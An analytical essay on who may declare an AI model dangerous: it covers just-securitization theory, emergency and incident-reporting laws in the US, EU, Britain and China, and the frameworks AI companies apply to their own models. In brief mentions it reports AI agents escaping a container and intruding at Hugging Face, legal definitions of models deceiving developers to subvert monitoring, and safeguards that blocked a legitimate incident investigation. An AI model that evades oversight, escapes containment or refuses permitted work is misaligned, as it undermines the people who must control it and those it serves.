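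None of the eleven conditions requires the minister to have legal authority or anyone's consent. Floyd leaves out legitimate authority because she follows the Copenhagen School in accepting that bodies other than states can securitize. She thinks a just referent and right intention already guard against people who raise an alarm for their own benefit. It would follow that an engineer who disabled the model against orders might be morally justified, while a minister with a valid warrant might not. That is plausible as ethics, but omitting authority leaves a serious gap in a guide for institutions, because outsiders can see whether a court reviewed the evidence but can't observe intentions.

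The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials in an emergency would stop to apply the tests. Gathering evidence and comparing outcomes takes time, and a securitizing actor argues that there is no time. Officials may also deny that they are securitizing anything. A government could gather some of this evidence beforehand, such as which hospitals depend on a model and how quickly the grid could switch to running without an internet connection.

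Fiona de Londras, a law professor, raises the opposite problem of measures that were never meant to end. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to make permanent changes to its criminal law on terrorist financing. A theory of exceptional measures may not cover these changes, because there is no emergency for officials to declare over. Restrictions on AI that begin in a crisis and become permanent law could fall outside Floyd's tests in the same way.

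### When an emergency measure becomes a duty

Officials may act when the conditions are met, but they are not obliged to. In her 2019 article, Floyd asked when a state must securitize and considered three readings of the just war idea of last resort.

Floyd rejects the strictest reading, on which a state must exhaust every alternative before it has a duty to take emergency measures. A state can always try another round of talks, so the duty would never arise. Yet some threats, such as a highly contagious and deadly disease, endanger everyone, and Floyd thinks a state would fail its citizens if it held back any available means. She also rejects the loosest reading, on which a state must securitize whenever that is the best option. Emergency measures might have a 51% chance of working and ordinary politics 49%, and she thinks so small an advantage cannot create a duty to do something that may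 kill people and weaken democracy. She prefers a middle reading, on which the duty begins once the state has tried plausible alternatives and they have failed. She admits that people may die while the state tries them.

Floyd's 2024 chapter develops this position. She calls the combination of just cause, right intention, proportionality and last resort the "must cause". Before officials have tried anything else, they have only a forecast that emergency measures would work best, and she thinks a forecast leaves them morally free to decide whether to use those measures. Once another approach has failed, they have stronger evidence and lose that freedom. Kieran Oberman's work on war suggests an objection. He argues that just wars are never optional, because a war either would impose too much on a state's own people, and so is impermissible, or is required. If he is right, it is hard to see why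 emergency measures should be optional. Floyd replies that governments can permissibly do more than duty demands, but her case relies heavily on the value of leaving officials a choice, which may matter little to people in danger.

How long officials should try ordinary measures depends on the threat. Floyd wants a period long enough for those measures to fail but short enough not to endanger people unnecessarily. In an outbreak of dengue fever, officials would know within days or weeks whether infections were falling, while judging measures against climate change might require 12 to 18 months of data. Officials can try several measures at once. They need not try any if there is clearly no time, as when ballistic missiles are already on their way.

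The minister might therefore ask the developer to block the suspicious accounts and the grid operator to disconnect its controls. She would have a duty to order the shutdown if the intrusions continued after two days, or immediately if an attack had already begun. She would owe this duty particularly to people inside the country, since Floyd (2024), in *States and the Obligation to Securitize*, regards a state's duty to them as overriding once the must cause is met. Its duty to people abroad can lapse if helping them is too burdensome. This could leave likely victims unprotected if the developer is in another country. *The Duty to Secure*, the book that contains both chapters, also discusses whether international organizations and non-state actors have such duties.

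### Risk management or threat identification

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer that ministers rarely faced this choice. They analyzed 25 documents and statements from US government bodies, technical experts and the media, and counted how often 30 codes appeared. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings and "regulation" 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "militarization" made up 1.60% and "regulation" 20.32%. They interpret the commission as identifying a threat, often from China, and the order as managing a risk.

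Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk management. They argue that talk of threats sustains a sense of crisis and helps governments bypass normal decision-making. Between rival states, it can speed up an AI race and, at the extreme, tempt one country to attack another's data centers. Regulators who manage risk can instead require test reports, as they do for medicines and aircraft, and over time AI can become a matter of ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede that permanent precaution can also do harm, because it can make insecurity seem normal and encourage people to police themselves. They also allow that national rivalry sometimes helps everyone. For example, if the United States made companies guard their model weights against China, terrorists would also find the weights harder to steal.

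Their count measures how institutions talked, not which approach worked better, so the recommendation rests mostly on theory and on experience with other issues. Both authors work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research, so they probably take the dangers seriously.

The strongest case against them concerns harm that is both fast and irreversible. A regulator who manages risk sets a safety margin, watches what happens and adjusts. This works for aircraft because the industry and its regulator survive a crash and can learn from it. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a pathogen capable of spreading worldwide, and its developer will publish the weights tomorrow. Nobody could recall the weights afterwards, and an outbreak could be the first clear sign that the safety margin was too small. Floyd's exception for incoming missiles would seem to apply, because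 waiting for ordinary measures to fail would mean waiting for the harm to occur. Mistakenly delaying publication for a week is also easier to recover from than mistakenly allowing it, which is permanent.

This argument is also easy to abuse. Securitizing speeches typically warn of a point of no return, so anyone who wants emergency powers has a reason to say that the harm will be fast and irreversible. Officials should have to show evidence of both, separately from evidence that the model is dangerous. In the minister's case, the developer could still switch the model off next week, which weakens the argument for acting tonight unless an attack is close. The pathogen case has no such fallback. The argument also gets weaker the longer a stop lasts, since a year's delay may keep a useful medicine or a security fix from people who need it.

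Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not rule out emergency measures, and suggest a hybrid that does not rely solely on identifying threats. Lawmakers could, for example, add a short stop order to a system of routine testing, and set its trigger and expiry date in advance. That would answer much of the case against risk management, as long as lawmakers foresaw the danger.

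## What the law says: who may declare and what follows

Most current AI laws require developers to report dangers, but few let anyone stop a model. American officials who want to stop one must rely on older statutes, which Congress wrote for wars, sanctions and trade, while the European Commission and the Chinese government have powers written with AI in mind. Comparing these powers requires knowing who may use each one, what must happen first, what it permits, when it expires and who can overturn the decision.

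### The federal label for cyber-capable models

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the NSA director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defense agency, before deciding which models are covered. The order's phrase "such a determination" is loose and could mean either choosing a general threshold or ruling on a particular model. Commentators usually take it to cover both.

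*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator like NIST, the federal standards institute. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging how well a model can hack, since it employs professional hackers, but it is less suited to explaining its judgment to anyone else. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead evaluation, because the order leaves the government's established model-testing function in a supporting role.

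Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is over the classified threshold without learning where the threshold is. The White House finalized its framework in August without publishing it, and also withheld the testing metrics and a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government keep the tests secret but publish a rough computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether they are under review. Publishing the screen would tell attackers very little and would make favoritism easier to spot.

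The order also directs CISA to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A finding that a model is good at breaking into computers can therefore widen access to that model, because defenders need the same skill.

The 30-day limit applies only to the period before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. On an ambitious reading, the order would let the government and a willing developer agree never to release the model to the public. The order also sets no expiry date for the label and no procedure for removing it.

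A developer that disputed the label would find it hard to challenge in court. The order creates no enforceable rights. The developer could try to sue under another law, but courts generally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a label in a voluntary scheme formally has none.

Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. When the Commerce Department suspended two Anthropic models ten days later, it relied on export controls, which section 3(c) doesn't restrict. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the suspension a stark contradiction of the order. That is wrong as a reading of the text, but it is more persuasive as a prediction of how companies will behave,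 since a developer that has watched a competitor suddenly lose its market may not feel free to decline an invitation.

The disclaimer also gave up little. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute, so the president probably didn't have the power he was renouncing.

The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about model architecture and training data. It also warns that federal systems holding such details would become a target for attackers.

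### What the general emergency statutes can reach

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define one. The declaration only makes available emergency powers that more than a hundred other statutes already contain, and he has to name the ones he intends to use. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which presidents do routinely. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later.

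Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so in practice Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency the president wants to keep. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the statute most likely to matter for AI. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president may then block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. These powers could reach a Chinese model that Americans use, foreign customers of an American model, or a foreign hacking group that rents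 computing power from an American company. President Biden's 2023 order relied on IEEPA to direct the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who train large models on their computers.

IEEPA covers only foreign threats, so it does not reach an American model that malfunctions in an American data center, however dangerous the model may be. The statute also exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges blocked an attempt to use IEEPA against the video app TikTok partly because of that exemption. A developer could argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers, or even published model weights. The argument seems stronger for answers, since people read them, than for weights, which are closer to a machine part.

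Courts can review what the president does under IEEPA, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the statute does not authorize tariffs. But if the case against a company rests on classified information, the government may show that information to the judge alone. The company would then have to answer evidence it hasn't seen, which is likely to be a common problem in disputes over dangerous AI capabilities.

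The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a supplier's other orders, direct the allocation of scarce materials and services, and demand information about industry. The president may use these powers when national defense requires it, and Congress has defined national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Biden used the act in a 2023 order to require AI developers to report their safety tests. A president could probably also use it to obtain computing capacity for a government team repairing software after an attack.

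The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping a model. An order to serve the government first doesn't stop a developer from serving other customers. Allocating all of the developer's computing power to other uses might, but a court could well ask whether Congress meant the act for that purpose. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

The three statutes therefore support Mark and Scher's suggestion that existing emergency powers might cover a dangerous model, but only if the threat is foreign. None of them clearly permits an order to switch off an American company's model if it is attacking American networks because of an accident. This gap makes inaction more likely, because a lawyer may advise that nothing can be done. It also encourages overreach, because an official determined to act has a reason to describe a domestic accident as a foreign threat.

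### Incident laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

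The three laws share most of their definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts serious injuries as well as deaths toward the 50-person threshold for a catastrophic risk, and requires all the harm to come from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
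- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risk from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

One kind of critical safety incident in the laws, unlike the others, does not require actual harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws exempt tests designed to elicit such behavior.

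An intrusion like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which caused no deaths or injuries and presumably less than $1 billion in damage, could qualify only under this deception category. But agents that escape a container haven't necessarily deceived the people who built it. A prosecutor might argue that there was deception if the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

The legislature deliberately narrowed the definition. The California Assembly's analysis records that amendments limited certain categories to incidents that result in harm. The statute's whistleblower chapter still uses a wider definition, which includes the theft of model weights even if it damages only property. But that chapter uses the definition to decide which employees are protected, so it does not extend the company's duty to report.

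The reporting deadlines differ. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, and the date of discovery can be disputed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the developer 72 hours, starting either when it determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. The Illinois version is better drafted, because a company can't delay the deadline by postponing its own determination. New York and Illinois both keep California's 24-hour deadline for imminent threats.

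State officials then review the report and may pass it to other parts of government. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and officials will publish only anonymized totals each year, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

SB 53 does not give the state power to pause or withdraw a model. According to Mission Local, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed would have required companies to maintain a kill switch, a requirement SB 53 left out. California's attorney general can sue a company that fails to report an incident, for up to $1 million per violation, reduced from an original maximum of $10 million. If the company argues that no incident occurred, a court makes the final decision, probably long after the event.

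Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines also apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. A small company with a very capable model therefore faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to report an incident. New York and Illinois limit their fines for failing to report in the same way, although they raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations.

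All three laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban covers exaggerating a danger as well as hiding it, which few other AI rules do. But it would be difficult to prove that an exaggeration was insincere, because a company can nearly always point to a researcher who believed it.

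New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a permit. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, and New York's amended law contains the same condition. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts but contains no finding about how dangerous the model is. In Illinois, the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 over a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

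From 2028, Illinois will also require annual audits by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework and the law's other transparency rules, but doesn't decide whether the model is too dangerous. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so an audit could expose a developer that recorded a dangerous capability and then didn't respond as it had promised.

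### Designation, alerts and recall under the EU AI Act

Like the American order, the EU's AI Act begins by labelling models, but the European label is compulsory and public. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

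Under Articles 51 and 52, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, though this number measures how widely a fault would spread more than how dangerous the model is. Once six months have passed since the designation, a developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

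A designated model can stay on the market, but its developer takes on duties under Article 55. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In Corry's terms this is riskification, because it imposes lasting precautions rather than an emergency measure.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for designation. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it, but the panel cannot compel it to act. The weakness of this arrangement is that outside experts may not know what the company's own engineers have found.

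The Act's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It covers a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers adds deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm.

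Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national regulators. The general deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of infrastructure. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For now, the relevant incident duty for frontier models is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

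The strongest power is in Article 93, under which the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Despite the word "request", a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 sets a surprisingly low threshold for a recall, requiring only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Before requiring a developer to mitigate a systemic risk, by contrast, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". EU judges would presumably demand comparable evidence for a recall anyway, because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate. But a company that received a recall order would have to win that point in court, because the legislators did not write it into the article.

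The procedural protections are better. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This resembles the fast hearing that would have made the security minister's suspension easier to defend. The developer can also ask the EU's courts to annul the measure, but it stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The Act sets no expiry date for restrictions, which is harder to justify because a danger can pass once engineers have repaired the vulnerable software.

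The powers in Articles 90 and 93, and the power to fine, have applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or recalled a general-purpose model in the first four months. That could be because no model warranted it, or because officials are reluctant to use an untested power against companies that European businesses depend on.

### Powers of direction in Britain and China

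Britain has no AI law. Its respected testing body, AISI, tests models by agreement with developers and cannot order a company to do anything. Ministers who wanted to stop a model would have to use legislation meant for other purposes.

The broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It applies to an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security. Damage to welfare includes disruption to energy, money, communications and health services. If the need is urgent and existing laws may not be enough, the government can make emergency regulations with almost the same reach as an act of Parliament. Ministers could use them to suspend a model that threatened the power grid if they could show that the suspension was proportionate.

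The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both houses don't approve them within seven days of their reaching Parliament. Courts can also strike them down. No government used Part 2 in the act's first two decades, even during the covid pandemic. These limits may be part of the reason, because ministers prefer powers that don't need both houses' approval within a week.

British ministers have narrower powers too. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can block or impose conditions on the acquisition of a sensitive company or asset, including software and algorithms. They could use this power to stop the sale of a model to a hostile buyer, but not to stop its existing owner from releasing it. They can also direct telecommunications companies, on national security grounds, to stop using a supplier's equipment or services, as they did with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei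 in 2022. A similar direction could remove an AI supplier's product from phone networks, but it would not stop banks or hospitals from using it.

Chinese regulators can act more directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies can order a company that breaks the law to suspend a public generative AI service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the violation is serious. Many of the violations concern forbidden content, so a regulator can use the same power against a dangerous system and a chatbot that discusses a banned subject. The company may ask for reconsideration or sue, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so neither offers much protection against a decision the party supports.

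China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, mentions AI security alongside threats such as cyberattacks. It requires officials to prepare but appears to set no specific trigger for an AI emergency. A separate cybersecurity law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major threat to public order.

China's shortest deadlines for reporting incidents come from cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a "relatively major" incident, and most other network operators have four. An incident qualifies if it causes direct losses of 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000. California's threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher. As a result, Chinese officials will hear about many more events, including a good number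 that turn out not to matter. A company with an hour to report also can't say much about the cause.

### The powers compared

| Power | Who declares | Trigger | What may follow | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | NSA director | Classified threshold for cyber capability | Voluntary early access for the government; joint choice of trusted partners | Up to 30 days for early access; none for the label | None in the order |
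| US: IEEPA, after a declaration under the National Emergencies Act | President | Unusual and extraordinary threat with a substantial foreign source | Blocked transactions and frozen property with a foreign interest | One year, renewable | Courts; Congress, subject to veto |
| US: Defense Production Act | President | National defense need | Priority orders, allocation, demands for information | None for most orders; Congress must renew most of the act | Courts |
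| California: SB 53 | Developer | Critical safety incident | Report to the state; fines up to $1 million for large developers that don't report | 15 days to report; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief in one | Report to the state; fines up to $3 million for repeat violations by large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Court, if the attorney general sues |
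| Illinois: SB 315, from 2027 | Developer | Reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | Report to the state; fines as in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Court, if the attorney general sues |
| EU: Articles 51–52 | Commission, or presumption from training computation | 10²⁵ operations, or equivalent capability or impact | Duties to test, reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents | No expiry; reassessment possible after six months | EU courts |
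| EU: Article 90 | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete EU-level risk, or that a model qualifies for designation | Commission may investigate or designate | None | Commission decides whether to act |
| EU: Articles 55 and 73 | Developer or provider | Serious incident | Report to the AI Office or national regulators | "Without undue delay" (55); 2 to 15 days (73, postponed with the high-risk rules) | EU or national courts, if a penalty follows |
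| EU: Article 93 | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | Hearing; EU courts |
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers | Threat of serious damage to welfare, environment or security | Emergency regulations | 30 days, with approval by Parliament within 7 | Parliament and courts |
| China: generative AI rules | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Serious or uncorrected violation | Suspension of the service | None | Reconsideration or lawsuit |

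Reporting rules differ when thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. In California the developer does not have to file an incident report with the state, because theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The same will be true in New York and Illinois when their laws take effect. In the EU, a developer that has signed the code of practice has five days to report the breach. One that hasn't signed could argue that the theft alone is not yet a serious incident under the Act. In China a company would probably have four hours to report the theft if its losses exceeded 5 million yuan.

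None of these laws can recover stolen weights. An early report would still help, because banks and utilities could start repairing their systems before the thieves learned to use the model. The American states have therefore chosen a definition that leaves out one of the events for which a warning would help most. They chose it because a broader definition would produce more reports of minor breaches and expose more company secrets. But a confidential report is far less burdensome than a suspension, so the law can reasonably require it on weaker evidence.

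A stolen model would cross borders, but no international body has a specific power to declare an AI system dangerous and require governments to respond. The European Commission can make decisions that bind companies doing business in the EU, but it cannot order an American or Chinese regulator to act. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 assesses evidence but has no power to give orders.

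The UN Security Council is a partial exception. Under the UN Charter, it can determine that almost any situation threatens international peace and require member states to take measures, as it did with terrorist financing in 2001. In principle, it could do the same over an AI system. But any of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and they include the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

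## What AI companies have declared about their own models and incidents

Companies have made most of the public declarations that an AI model is dangerous, because they test their models before anyone else can. If a company finds a danger, it needs no statute to delay the release, limit who may use the model or shut it down. In doing so, it mostly follows rules it wrote itself.

### How a framework turns a test result into a safeguard

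A company's safety framework is its published policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly.

The process starts from a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain such a weapon and use it. No company can test for this directly, because a successful test would produce a weapon. Evaluators instead give the model exam questions about laboratory work, ask biologists to probe it, and compare how well volunteers do on paper exercises with and without its help.

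If the model scores low on the easier tests, the company can rule out the dangerous capability and release the model with ordinary protections. A high score is harder to interpret, because a person who gets correct answers from a model may still fail in a laboratory. The company can then run harder tests or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a designation to the company's leaders, who decide. A "High" model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development as well. The usual safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Companies also watch for suspicious accounts and restrict which employees can copy the weights.

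The company controls each of these steps, including the wording of the threshold. Anthropic put three revised versions of its policy into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, set out updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible, because the early thresholds were guesses and many of the tests have become too easy for the models. But a company can also revise a threshold to avoid the consequences of crossing it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or sidestep a threshold whenever crossing it looks harmless.

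Competition can also weaken companies' own safety rules. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

### Designations made without proof

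On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its weapons threshold, as it had ruled out for every earlier model, but it had not established that Opus 4 did cross it. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants who used Opus 4 scored 63% on a planning exercise about biological weapons, compared with 25% for participants who had only the internet. The difference is large, but someone with a better plan would still be far from having a working weapon.

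OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It designated the system "High" for biology and chemistry while conceding it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had in effect reversed the burden of proof. A rule that demands proof of danger would have left a model with ordinary protections after an ambiguous result, but these companies added extra ones. This approach makes companies less likely to fail to act on a real danger, but it also produces more false alarms. The trade-off seems reasonable here because the measures were mild. Both products went on sale the same day, and the extra protections mainly affected people who asked about dangerous biology or chemistry. The same evidence would have been too weak to justify an order to withdraw the models.

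Safeguards can still harm people who pose no danger. When Hugging Face investigated the 2026 break-in to its systems, it first gave the attack records to commercial frontier models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

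A designation also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but for most of a year neither the company nor its customers knew that the protection was incomplete.

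### Withholding a model from the public

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), but published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

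When OpenAI delayed releasing the full-sized GPT-2, critics accused it of seeking publicity and complained that other researchers couldn't check a model they didn't have. The lack of misuse doesn't prove the critics right, because the delay might have prevented some. But two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, and no wave of abuse followed that either. The alarm was probably premature for GPT-2 itself, but it did little harm, since the public waited nine months for a model with few practical uses.

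On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to about a dozen large organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic said in a later post that it had found the model could discover and exploit software flaws on its own. The company wanted defenders to repair those flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

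Outsiders could check much more of this claim than of OpenAI's 2019 claim. Software makers received reports of specific flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. AISI's tests on simulated networks also supported the claim. The claim was therefore sound, but that alone doesn't show that withholding the model was right.

Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision to restrict access. Its most consequential restriction of the year came from its executives' judgment, and the policy set no test for when the restriction should end or who should receive access in the meantime. The choice of partners mattered because a bank in the program could find its own weaknesses months before a bank outside it. A government agency that gave out such an advantage would normally have to explain its criteria. By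 June, Anthropic was offering newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government had taken over the decision about access.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy also covers the use of AI to build better AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) links the threshold to AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. If models speed up the work on their successors, people have less time to find out what each new model can do.

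In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still called a true figure above two plausible.

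METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

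The public wording was accurate if 1.97 was the right number, but readers would have thought the threshold was some way off. That is a fault in a warning system, though a less serious one than hiding a dangerous capability. METR agreed that the risk was low, which is evidence against Anthropic covering up an emergency.

METR also published its own estimate on November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On a composite of many benchmarks, the rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as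 quickly as a year before, omitting that the estimate applied only to well-specified tasks.

Even if the pace had doubled, Anthropic might not have met its threshold, because AI may not have caused the whole increase. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it. At that share, if the total pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it only to 1.8. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have had to reach 2.25, since 80% of 1.25 is 1. Both 2 and 2.25 are well within METR's range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nonetheless read the assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

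Anthropic made its declaration in documents for investors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On November 2 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had determined that the company had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

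A company that can declare a threshold met based on what it expects doesn't have to wait for the danger to arrive, but outsiders can't test an expectation. They also had little else to test, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

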